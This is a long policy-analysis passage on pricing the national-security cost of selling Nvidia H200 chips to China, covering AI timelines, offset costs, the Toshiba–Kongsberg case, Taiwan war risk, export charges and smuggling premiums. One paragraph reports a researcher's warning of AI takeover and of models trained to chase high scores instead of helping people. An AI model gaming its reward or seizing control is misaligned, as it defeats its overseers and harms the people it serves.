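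A rival might also act first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any country that came close to a strategic monopoly to face sabotage, from cyberattacks on its AI projects to strikes on its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. If they are right, extending an already long lead is worth less than it seems, because rivals would try to stop the leader from using it, and it also brings a risk of war. Selling chips to China might make Beijing less desperate, or it might produce two close competitors who each fear that the other is about to pull far ahead.

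People who expect a decisive lead tend to focus on the largest single AI project in each country. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but thought it mattered more whether China could gather enough for one laboratory to keep up. It thought China probably could, at least for clusters of the size American companies were then building.

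Whether the contest is between national compute stocks or between each country's largest project matters a great deal if AI is decisive. With a decisiveness of 3, a sale of 900,000 H200s that raises Chinese compute by 21% lowers America's chance of prevailing by 0.002 if the contest is between national stocks at a ratio of 7:1 in America's favor. If it is between the largest projects at 2:1, and China's project also grows by 21%, the chance falls by 0.070, about thirty times as much.

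The best recent evidence for self-improvement is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably with AI's help. A one-time doubling is far from enough to support this argument, which requires progress to keep accelerating. That happens only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. METR's data cover too short a period to show whether it does.

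### Short and long timelines

Many of these disagreements are about timing. Someone can believe that a lead would confer little power in 2027, a steady advantage in 2032 and decisive power in 2040. H200s sold today will no longer be used to train leading models by about the end of 2030, so their effect depends heavily on what AI can do by then.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a lead in AI to confer a lot of power. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason. By Patel's reasoning, the same shipment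 of chips would be far more dangerous under the later forecast than under the earlier one.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work.

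A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a longer wait still. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The panel answered in April and May, before many of the results that changed Patel's mind. The forecasts also concern different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but changing the milestone wouldn't close the gap between 2030 and 2050.

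Suppose the sale causes the 0.070 fall only if AI begins to improve itself rapidly while the H200s are still useful, and otherwise does no harm. An analyst who gives this an 80% chance should expect a fall of 0.056. At 20%, the expected fall is 0.014, and at 5% it is 0.0035. The first estimate is 16 times the last, even if all three analysts agree about the chips, the stake and the decisiveness of AI. Someone who thinks rapid self-improvement is unlikely, as Erdil does at 20%, can still find that it accounts for most of the expected loss.

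Short timelines don't always make the American lead more valuable. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training teaches models to earn high scores instead of helping people. If AI systems took control, neither Washington nor Beijing would have prevailed, and the lead would have given the United States no lasting advantage. Before then, however, the lead could be very valuable if American companies used it to slow down and test their models more carefully. A sale that shortened the lead would leave them less time to do so, though they may not have intended to use it that way.

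CSIS argued that in the near term China could assemble enough chips for a leading model from imports, smuggling and its own factories, but not once a single model required millions of them, perhaps by 2030. On that view, a sale changes little if AGI arrives in 2027, because China already has enough compute to compete. It does the most damage if AGI arrives around 2030, when the extra chips might keep a Chinese laboratory competitive. If AGI arrives in 2040, Erdil's date, the chips will be long obsolete, and the sale will matter only through its effect on the Chinese chip industry.

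## Pricing by the cost of restoring the advantage

A country that loses a military advantage can sometimes buy it back. If a rival's new radar can detect the country's bombers, the country can fit them with jammers. The price of the jammers then gives a dollar value for the loss, without anyone having to decide what national power is worth. The offset cost of a sale is what the seller's country would have to spend to restore the advantage it lost through the sale. American officials often argued this way in the Cold War. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, intelligence experts complained that major portions of US defence spending only offset Soviet weapons that American inventions had made possible.

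The calculation has four steps.

1. Identify what the rival can do because of the sale that it couldn't have done otherwise.
2. Find the cheapest countermeasure.
3. Price it.
4. Subtract what the seller's country would have spent on it anyway.

Subtracting what would have been spent anyway can remove most of the total. Suppose a rival's quieter submarines make a navy want 50 new listening stations at $100 million each, or $5 billion in total. If the navy had already planned 30 of them, the sale adds only the other 20, which cost $2 billion. If the rival would have quietened its submarines five years later without the chips, the navy would have needed those 20 stations eventually, and the sale only makes it pay for them sooner. At an interest rate of 4%, paying $2 billion five years early costs about $360 million.

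### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The best-documented attempt to price a sale this way concerns submarine propellers, whose noise other vessels can hear from far away. John Walker's spy ring, which sold US Navy secrets to the KGB, warned the Soviet Union that the Americans were tracking its submarines by that noise. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), the Soviets then searched the West for machine tools that could cut quieter propellers.

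In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. The Soviets wanted Toshiba Machine's MBP-110, a two-storey milling machine that could shape a 30-foot propeller while controlling nine axes of movement at once. Cocom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, allowed sales of only two-axis machines. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian site in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computer controllers.

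King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* puts the price of four nine-axis machines at $17.4 million. All four had reached a Leningrad shipyard by August 1983, and smaller five-axis machines followed in late 1984. A press article in *Soviet Trade* (1987), a folder of White House papers from the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, says each nine-axis machine could make 12 to 17 propellers a year. At that rate, the four machines could have made a propeller for each of the Soviet navy's 350 submarines in five to seven years.

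The sale was exposed because Hitori Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, fell out with the firm and wrote to Cocom's chairman in December 1985. The Japanese government asked Toshiba Machine about it, accepted the company's denial and rejected American complaints for over a year. After the American press reported the sale in April 1987, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. The Los Angeles Times article *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reported that a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000.

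Congress passed its own sanctions in 1988 and wrote the idea of an offset cost into the law. One condition in the U.S. Code for easing the sanctions on a parent company was that their impact be "proportionate to the increased defense expenditures imposed on the United States". Applying that condition required a figure for those expenditures.

### From $1 billion to $30 billion

The Pentagon gave the lowest estimate, saying that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The conservative columnist Phyllis Schlafly wrote that the money would pay for advanced sensors to compensate for the quieter propellers. Wrubel cites a newspaper report that modifying American detection equipment could cost more than $10 billion.

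Wrubel also cites the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, in which a Pentagon official expected the United States to need $25–30 billion for antisubmarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years. In September 1987 the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine put the American government's price for a new generation of antisubmarine equipment at about $30 billion, and reported that Washington was seeking damages from Japan and Norway. Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman from California, used the same total for a different purchase, arguing that the country would have to spend $30 billion on 30 new nuclear submarines within ten years.

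These published estimates run from about 60 to 1,700 times the price of the machines, but the higher ones probably include a lot of money that the United States would have spent anyway. In March 1987, a month before the scandal became public, Congress's auditors testified that the Navy already planned to request at least 28 of its new Seawolf attack submarines by 2000, at an estimated cost of $29 billion (GAO, *Status of the Navy's New Seawolf Attack Submarine*, 1987). If Hunter's 30 submarines included those 28, the sale added two submarines and about $1 billion. The full $30 billion is an offset cost only if Hunter meant 30 submarines beyond those already planned.

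The Pentagon official's $25–30 billion has a different problem, which is that it may count in full spending that the sale only brought forward. Spread over 15 to 20 years, it comes to $1.25–2 billion a year, and the United States was already spending billions every year on submarines and ways to find them. The official also thought the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, which implies that they would eventually have made the same advances themselves. Hunter's letter to a newspaper, *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets*, likewise accepted that the Soviets could have developed the technology on their own, and said that buying it had saved them "time and money". In that case the sale made the United States spend the money seven to ten years early. At 4% interest, and treating the whole sum as a single payment, that would cost $6–10 billion. This figure is calculated from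 the official's numbers, and nobody in 1987 seems to have put the cost that way.

Officials also disagreed about how much the United States had lost. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO had been able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only 10. Hunter said the detection range had fallen by half. A listening device covers a circle, so a navy needs four times as many devices to cover the same area if their range halves, and 400 times as many if it falls from 200 miles to 10.

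Some of the people giving these figures wanted a larger budget. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer who worked on the affair recalls that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and antisubmarine technology. The Los Angeles Times article *Was Toshiba Flap a U.S. Bid to Horn In on Fighter Deal?* reports that business leaders in Tokyo thought the Pentagon had exaggerated the threat, though they had an interest in thinking so.

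A government's actual spending is better evidence of the cost than its officials' estimates. In the autumn of 1987 Congress authorised $112.8 million for a new programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's (1989) account of the agency's submarine research. Even if the Toshiba sale was the only reason for the programme, this was about a ninth of the Pentagon's lowest estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Envoy to U.S. Pleads for No Ban on Toshiba's Products* reported that Japan also agreed to help develop new detection technology, so an ally would have paid part of the cost.

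The Seawolf programme shows how wrong a long-range estimate can be. The Navy had capped the price at $1 billion a submarine. By January 1992 the price was $2 billion and President Bush proposed cancelling the programme, according to press reports collected in the Naval Submarine League's *SEA WOLF Cancellation*. The Soviet Union had dissolved a month earlier. An official who counted 15 to 20 years of extra spending in 1987 was assuming the rivalry would last that long, but it ended in less than five years.

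### What else made the submarines quieter

Toshiba replied that the Soviets already had such machines, and its lawyers reported that employees installing its equipment in 1983 had seen similar tools from a French company, Forest Line. An American official answered that the French equipment was there first, "but the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Norwegian police reportedly traced three French machines with Kongsberg controls to the same shipyard in the mid-1970s. Those machines had four or five controlled axes, compared with nine on Toshiba's MBP-110.

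The number of axes may have mattered less than American officials first thought. Wrubel notes that by June 1987 they believed the Soviets were making submarine propellers on Toshiba's five-axis machines and using the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If so, the French machines were a much closer substitute than the official suggested. Toshiba's five-axis machines reached Leningrad only in late 1984, so they can't have made any submarine quieter before then. Hunter insisted that the technology had helped quieten submarines that entered service between 1981 and 1984, but Toshiba had not delivered the nine-axis machines for most of that period either.

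Propellers were only one source of noise. The antisubmarine expert in the Reagan Library's press article attributed the quieter submarines to the new propellers "in combination with" quieter pumps, gears and other machinery, and said that countering all of these changes would cost billions. Wrubel writes that the Soviets had made advances of their own, including new classes of attack submarine that were 100 times quieter than older ones. The U.S. Naval Institute's magazine noted that a navy can change the propeller on an existing submarine, whereas most other kinds of quieting require a new design. The machines therefore plausibly helped older submarines most.

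It's hard to divide the bill among these causes, because each one's effect depends on the others. A better propeller does little for a submarine whose gears are still loud, but it may make a large difference once everything else is quiet. The $1 billion and $30 billion figures both estimate the cost of countering the quieter submarines, and neither comes with an estimate of how much of the quieting Toshiba caused.

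### The Soviet accounts

Unusually, figures also exist for what the buyer gained. In September 1985 the US government published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which was based on Soviet records. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, sent out copies with a covering note, listed in the agency's archive as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985).

The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development, collected requests for Western equipment and documents from twelve industries and passed them to the KGB and other agencies. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year to pay for them, or $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. According to its annual reports, the acquisitions saved 1.4 billion rubles in research money from 1976 to 1980. The two ministries that saved most, one responsible for aircraft and the other for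 armour and optics, accounted for nearly half a billion rubles of that. The American paper equated their savings with $800 million and more than 100,000 years of scientists' work.

The savings figures cover salaries and other running costs but not buildings or equipment, and they count a saving only in the year of the acquisition, even if it lasted longer. Soviet managers tended to exaggerate their savings, but the American paper still judged the totals conservative. Over five years the commission set aside 2.5 billion rubles and reported saving 1.4 billion. It may not have spent the whole fund, since it met only about a third of its requests each year. It probably also wanted benefits that these figures omit, above all better weapons sooner.

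The paper's clearest example is the radar of the American F-18 fighter. Documents on the radar saved Soviet designers about five years and 35 million rubles, equivalent to $55 million of research. The designers also used the documents to plan a new missile and work out how to jam the F-18. The $55 million is what the Soviets would otherwise have paid their own engineers. The American offset cost is the cost of dealing with better Soviet fighters five years early, which has no fixed relation to Soviet salaries. If the United States had responded by fitting 1,000 aircraft with $1 million jammers five years ahead of schedule, it would have lost about $180 million in interest at 4%, more than three times what the Soviets saved. This hypothetical response shows how a small saving for the buyer can lead to a large cost for the seller.

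The offset cost can also be smaller than the rival's saving. According to the American paper, Soviet armour technology was already at least as good as the West's, so Western designs that saved the tank industry money may have required little or no American response. Such a saving still does the kind of harm Joanne Gowa described, because it frees money for other weapons. The full cost of a sale includes that harm as well as the offset cost.

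Another Pentagon study from 1985, *Assessing the Effect of Technology Transfer on U.S./Western Security*, tried to price exports that the government had blocked. This is harder than pricing a completed sale, because nobody can observe what the buyer would have done with the goods. A National Academies panel put the cost of the controls at $9 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel also reviewed the intelligence on the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* confirms that this effort was massive and "frequently effective", but says the panel needed judgement and intuition to fill gaps in the information.

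### Buying back an advantage in compute

AI chips resemble the propeller machines in one respect. The buyer benefits from what the equipment produces, without having to copy it. The most direct countermeasure for the United States is to add computing power of its own. To restore the compute ratio, it has to grow by the same percentage as China:

extra compute needed = compute sold × (American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

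The estimates given earlier imply that at the end of 2026 the United States would have about 34 million H100-equivalents and China about 4.2 million, including the capacity it rents abroad. To preserve that ratio of about 8:1, the United States would have to add eight chips for every equivalent chip sold to China. American buyers can get more performance per dollar, because H200s deliver only about 70% as much as the best Blackwell chips for the same money. If the gap matters rather than the ratio, the United States would only have to match China's gain one for one.

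The table shows the cost of both responses for the two orders used earlier. The offset costs are illustrative and cover chips and other computing equipment, but not buildings or electricity.

| Order | Revenue at $27,000 a chip | Cost of restoring the ratio | Cost of restoring the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89,000 H200s | $2.4 billion | $13.6 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 900,000 H200s | $24 billion | $138 billion | $17 billion |

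If the American lead is measured as a ratio, offsetting the sale costs nearly six times the revenue from it. The multiple grows with the lead, because a country that is further ahead has to buy more chips to keep the same ratio. This is odd for a measure of harm, since under the contest function a very large lead usually makes each extra Chinese chip less dangerous.

These prices assume that the chips are available. Restoring the ratio after the larger order would take 7.3 million H100-equivalents, or 37% more than the United States was already expected to add in 2026, and manufacturers already had more orders than they could fill. The American government could outbid other buyers, which would raise the price for everyone, or it could wait. Waiting too long would defeat the purpose, because China would already have gotten much of the use out of its chips.

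Unlike a submarine, a data centre earns revenue. If American companies could earn back 75% of the cost of the extra chips by renting them out or running models on them, restoring the ratio after the smaller order would cost a net $3.4 billion instead of $13.6 billion. Companies presumably buy chips until the last one is worth about what it costs, so the first extra ones might need only a small subsidy, but several million more would be harder to use profitably.

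More chips may not be the cheapest countermeasure either. In the earlier example about software flaws, selling 900,000 H200s brought a dangerous Chinese model forward by 1.7 months. To have as few flaws open when it arrived as without the sale, companies would have to make repairs about 27% faster. If they spend $10 billion a year on this work and the cost rises in proportion, they would spend an extra $2.7 billion a year, or about $11 billion over the four years the chips are most useful. That is a twelfth of the cost of restoring the ratio, but it would protect only against hacking, not against Chinese codebreaking or weapons design.

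Washington could also try to offset a sale by stopping an equal amount of smuggled compute. Smugglers brought China roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, so stopping about a fifth of that flow would offset the smaller order. Even stopping all of it wouldn't offset the larger order, which is nearly twice the size. But if catching smugglers is worth the money regardless of the sale, the government should do it anyway, and it can't count the chips it stops as compensation for the ones it sold.

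### When the offset isn't worth buying

A country doesn't have to restore every advantage it loses. With a decisiveness of 1 and the stocks given above, the sale of 89,000 H200s lowers America's chance of prevailing by about 0.002. At a stake of $1 trillion, that is a loss of $2.1 billion. Spending $13.6 billion on chips to reverse it would waste most of the money, so the sensible response is to accept the loss, and the sale would cost $2.1 billion. At a stake of $10 trillion, the loss would be $21 billion, so the chips would be worth buying and the sale would cost no more than their price. The loss equals the price of the chips at a stake of about $6.6 trillion.

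The offset cost is therefore an upper limit on the damage, provided that the countermeasure is available in time and works completely. An analyst can use it without choosing a stake only if the country would buy the countermeasure. The propeller sale cost $30 billion only if the United States would rather have paid that much than accept submarines that were harder to find.

Sometimes money can't restore the advantage. The United States couldn't take back what Soviet engineers had learned about the F-18's radar. If a Chinese laboratory uses H200s to train a model and then lets anyone download it, buying American chips later may help defend against the model but can't withdraw it. And if a few months' lead at the right moment let one country disarm the other, as some people expect, nothing the loser bought afterwards would help. The offset method gives no figure for sales that carry this kind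 of risk, though they could do the most damage.

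## Pricing by war risk, lost income and what people pay

When money can't restore an advantage, an analyst has to price the harm itself. That means estimating how much the sale raises the risk of war or, if the main worry is commercial, how much income would move to the rival. An analyst can also look at what governments and companies already pay for security or for chips.

### The cost of a war times the change in its probability

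The war-risk method multiplies two numbers:

cost of the sale = cost of a war × change in the chance of war

Analysts usually use the example of a war over Taiwan, because China claims the island, the United States might defend it, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. If a chip sale raised the chance of that war from 2% to 2.1%, it would add $10.6 billion to the expected cost. Other countries would bear most of this. American GDP would fall by 6.6%, or about $2.1 trillion, so the cost of the sale would be $2.1 billion if only American losses were counted.

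The model behind these figures combines a chip shortage, a collapse in trade and a financial shock. Losing Taiwan's factories would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that output of goods containing chips falls in line with chip supply, and that all trade between the United States and China stops. If every industry that uses chips shut down completely, the global loss would exceed 15%.

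Other estimates measure different things. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated the economic activity that a blockade of Taiwan would put at risk before any government response. With the Atlantic Council (2023), a Washington think tank, it also estimated the trade and financial flows that severe sanctions on China would disrupt. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* gives the January 2024 version of the Bloomberg estimate, and CNA's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026) covers a newer study that Bloomberg reported in June 2026. The table's dollar amounts for the blockade and the June study are converted from percentages of global GDP.

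| Source | What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Activity at risk in a blockade | Well over $2 trillion |
| Atlantic Council | Trade and finance disrupted by severe sanctions | Over $3 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Global output lost in a year-long blockade | $5.9 trillion |
| CNA, June 2026 | Global output lost in a war | Over $8.8 trillion |
| The Day, January 2024 | Global output lost in a war | About $10 trillion |
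| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Global output lost in a war | $10.6 trillion |

The three estimates for a war are close together, but they all come from Bloomberg's reporting or research, and their details have changed more than their totals. The 2024 version put China's loss at 16.7% of GDP, according to USIP's *Costly Conflict*, while the February 2026 version puts it at 11%. Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* calls any such figure inherently speculative, partly because companies don't publish much of the data on chip supply chains.

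The $10.6 trillion estimate also leaves out deaths, and it is based on a war in which nobody uses nuclear weapons or attacks the American or Chinese homeland. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan* describes a scenario in which a failed Chinese invasion kills 5,000 American military personnel and 1,000 American civilians. At $13 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use to assess safety rules, those deaths would add $78 billion, or about 4% of the American economic loss. A nuclear exchange could kill thousands of times as many people.

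### Why nobody can measure the change in risk

Bloomberg Economics calls the probability of war low for now and gives no number. The method requires knowing how much one sale changes that probability, so even a good estimate of the probability itself wouldn't be enough. If the true annual chance of war were 2% without chip sales and 2.1% with them, a researcher would need about 315,000 years of observations under each policy to detect the difference reliably.

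An analyst can only get this number by combining smaller guesses. Suppose there is a 20% chance in the next five years of a crisis in which Beijing seriously considers invading, and that better AI raises the chance it goes ahead from 10% to 10.5%. Multiplying 20% by half a percentage point gives the tenth of a point used above. If better AI raised the chance to 11% instead, the cost of the sale would double, and no evidence could show which guess was right.

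Chip sales might raise the risk of war or lower it. The argument that they raise it is that AI would strengthen China's armed forces and make an invasion look more likely to succeed. Bloomberg Economics thinks Beijing will become more willing to use force as its capabilities grow, which supports this argument if the chips add to those capabilities.

The opposite argument is that Chinese companies that depend on chips from Taiwan have a reason to want peace there, because a war would cut off their supply. Denying them the chips weakens that reason. It might also convince Chinese leaders that their position will only get worse, giving them a motive to act early.

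The dependence argument is weak because licensed sales are small compared with what a war would cost China. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia would sell China about $10 billion of chips a year, while the war that Bloomberg Economics describes would cost China about $2.3 trillion. The argument about acting early is harder to dismiss because it depends on what Chinese leaders believe. But chips may have little effect on their decision. *If China Attacks Taiwan* suggests that Xi Jinping would probably use force, even expecting heavy casualties, if he thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently with Washington's support.

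Each tenth of a percentage point of war risk is therefore worth $2.1 billion in expected losses to the United States alone, and a sale could either raise or lower that risk. Bloomberg Economics considers a further rise in tensions, without a war or blockade, the most likely of its five scenarios and puts the American loss at 0.2% of GDP, or $64 billion. A sale that made this scenario 3.3 percentage points more likely would cause as much expected damage as one that raised the risk of war by a tenth of a point.

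### Income that moves to the rival

A sale might also cost the United States money if Chinese companies used the chips to win customers from American ones:

lost income = yearly profits at stake × share that the sale moves to the rival × number of years

The profits at stake depend on how much AI adds to the economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated how many tasks AI could profitably take over and how much each would save, and concluded that it would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over a decade. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments that year and found it plausible, though far from certain, that AI able to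 replace most human labour would make the economy grow at about ten times its current rate.

The table applies each forecast to an American economy of $31.8 trillion. The last row is an illustration that assumes growth of 30% a year for ten years.

| Forecast | Added to GDP | Added output a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 1.1% | $350 billion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% | $480 billion |
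| Goldman Sachs | 7% | $2.2 trillion |
| Tenfold faster growth | About thirteenfold | About $400 trillion |

The last figure is more than a thousand times the first. All of these forecasts predate the AI models of 2026. Acemoglu's is probably too low because it rests on studies of what AI could do in 2023. But the last row requires a kind of 30% annual growth that nobody has seen in any economy.

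Most of this added output would benefit customers rather than become profit that a rival could take. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with nearly all the rest going to customers through lower prices and better products. If Goldman Sachs were right about a gain of $7 trillion a year worldwide, and AI developers kept 2.2% of it, their profits would be $154 billion a year. A sale that moved 1% of those profits from American to Chinese companies for four years would cost the United States $6.2 billion. Applying the same 1% to the whole $7 trillion would give $280 billion over the same period, 45 times as much, but would count any productivity that AI added to Chinese factories as an American loss.

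AI developers might keep a larger share than past innovators did, because so few companies can afford to train the best models. If they kept 20%, the loss would be $56 billion. But the profits American companies lose don't always go to China. When a business in Ohio switches to a Chinese model that anyone can download, most of the American developer's lost profit becomes a saving for that business.

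Growth in China can also benefit the United States, since richer Chinese customers buy more from abroad and Chinese discoveries in medicine can help American patients. But some of the added income pays for weapons, which is the harm Joanne Gowa described. China spends about 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If imported chips added $20 billion a year to Chinese output and the government spent the same share of it on the military, military spending would rise by $340 million a year.

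The weakest input is the share of profits that a sale moves. An order of 89,000 H200s adds about 2% to the compute available to China, but no published study converts a percentage of compute into a percentage of the market. American companies also compete with each other, so a customer who leaves one may go to another.

### What defence budgets reveal

Revealed preference infers the cost from what countries spend on their militaries, rather than from forecasts. By Alekseev and Lin's reasoning, a 1% rise in a rival's forces costs the United States about 1% of its own military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put that spending at $997 billion in 2024, so the cost would be about $10 billion a year.

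To apply this to chips, an analyst has to decide how much of a country's military strength comes from compute. The 2% rise in Chinese compute would cost the United States $20 billion a year if compute were the only source of strength, and $1 billion a year if it accounted for a twentieth of it. The analyst can't tell from the budget which figure is closer, because the budget covers submarines, pensions and fuel as well as data centres.

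It also reveals priorities that Congress and the president have besides China. American forces deter Russia and Iran too, and members of Congress protect jobs in their districts. For years they stopped the Air Force from retiring the A-10 attack aircraft and spending the money on newer planes. The $10 billion is too high if some of the last dollars in the budget buy jobs instead of security, and too low if voters would have accepted a larger budget but Congress failed to pass one.

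Estimates of the whole stake inferred from military spending are even less certain. For the American economy of 2026, Alekseev and Lin's come to about $11 trillion without existing weapons and $80 trillion with them.

### The 15% and 25% charges

The US government's charges on chip sales look like the corrective tax described earlier. If the 25% charge equalled the harm, each H200 sold at $27,000 would cause $6,750 of harm, and the October quarter's $2.4 billion of sales would have caused $600 million of harm.

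The rate came from bargaining, not from an estimate of the harm the chips could do. According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, President Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales and then agreed to 15%. The government also wanted Chinese materials in return. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets. The 15% leaves out the value of those shipments.

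Even a government that knew the exact harm would struggle to charge for it openly. The Constitution bans even small export taxes. Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms its still figuring out the legality* recounts that in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled against a harbour charge of 0.125% on the value of exported cargo. The 2018 export control law also forbids any fee for considering a licence application, and an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that a share of sales revenue is such a fee. A bill from Rep. Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, would prohibit the federal government from collecting these payments, and says that controls on exports to China should be based on assessments of national security and economic competitiveness.

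The import tariff behind the 25% charge exempts nearly every use of the chips inside the United States, as Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* notes. It therefore falls almost entirely on chips that are re-exported. Some H200s bound for China might avoid it, because a separate deal lets Taiwanese companies that build American factories import a certain amount duty-free.

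The charges show that Nvidia preferred keeping three-quarters of the revenue to making no sale, and that the administration preferred the whole bargain, including the minerals, to a ban. An official who thought the sales did no harm could still have asked for 25% because Nvidia was willing to pay it, so we can't infer from the charge how much harm the administration expected.

### Smuggling premiums

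No official sets the price of chips on China's black market. In July 2025 a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold there for between $420,000 and $490,000, a 50% markup, according to DIGITIMES. By April 2026 a server with the newer B300 cost about $1 million, compared with an American list price of around $550,000 (The Next Web, 2026). OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* gives a price of $1.1 million in China and only $400,000 in America, so the size of the markup is uncertain. In late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

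The premium on a server thus rose from about $150,000 to about $2.8 million in sixteen months. Part of the increase reflects a better chip, but the B300 isn't eighteen times as useful to China's armed forces as the earlier chip. Supply had also shrunk, which Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* attributes to both the American crackdown and a Chinese customs freeze on chips that Washington had approved. Even servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. When enforcement was looser, there was sometimes no premium. An earlier report in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* found that Nvidia's high-end chips cost less to access in China than in the United States.

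Outside China, the November rule on remote access had the opposite effect. Data centres elsewhere in Asia had ordered chips to rent to Chinese companies and then no longer needed all of them. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s and that rental prices had dipped. The premium in Shenzhen therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to get a chip across the border.

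The smuggling premium reflects what the keenest Chinese buyers will pay for one more server, including the smuggler's reward for risking prison. A company that wants the server for online shopping pays the same as one that wants it for codebreaking, so the premium doesn't include a security cost. An analyst also can't multiply it by 89,000 chips, because a legal shipment that large would lower the price. The premium is more useful for the first step of the chain, from chips to compute. Buyers who pay five times the American price evidently can't get enough substitutes from Huawei, which suggests that a legal sale would add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese chips.

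### Chips that Beijing keeps out

The Chinese government's behaviour seems to suggest the opposite. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing had begun admitting some H200s by August. But Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, probably up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. At $27,000 each, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November were worth about $16 billion. If they stay useful for four years, each year in storage wastes about $4 billion of computing.

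Beijing restricts the chips partly to protect Huawei and limit its dependence on Washington. Its restrictions show that it values self-reliance at more than the roughly $4 billion a year of computing it gives up. They don't prove that the chips add little to Chinese power, as someone who favours sales might argue. Beijing lets companies use licensed chips abroad, which suggests that it wants the computing without the dependence.

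Chinese companies and their government therefore give opposite signals about the same kind of product. The companies consider what a server will earn, while the government is concerned with how its chip industry might develop. Neither has any reason to account for the loss to American security. If Beijing's restrictions help Huawei catch up, they might harm the United States more in the long run than the H200s would have.

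### When a tiny chance outweighs everything else

So far the largest losses have been wars and lost markets from which a country could recover. Some people fear that AI could let one country dominate the others permanently, or could kill nearly everyone. If losing the contest cost America a tenth of its income forever, the damage would be $80 trillion with future losses discounted at 4% a year, or $318 trillion at 1%. If a sale raised the chance of this by one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $8 billion at the higher discount rate or $32 billion at the lower one.

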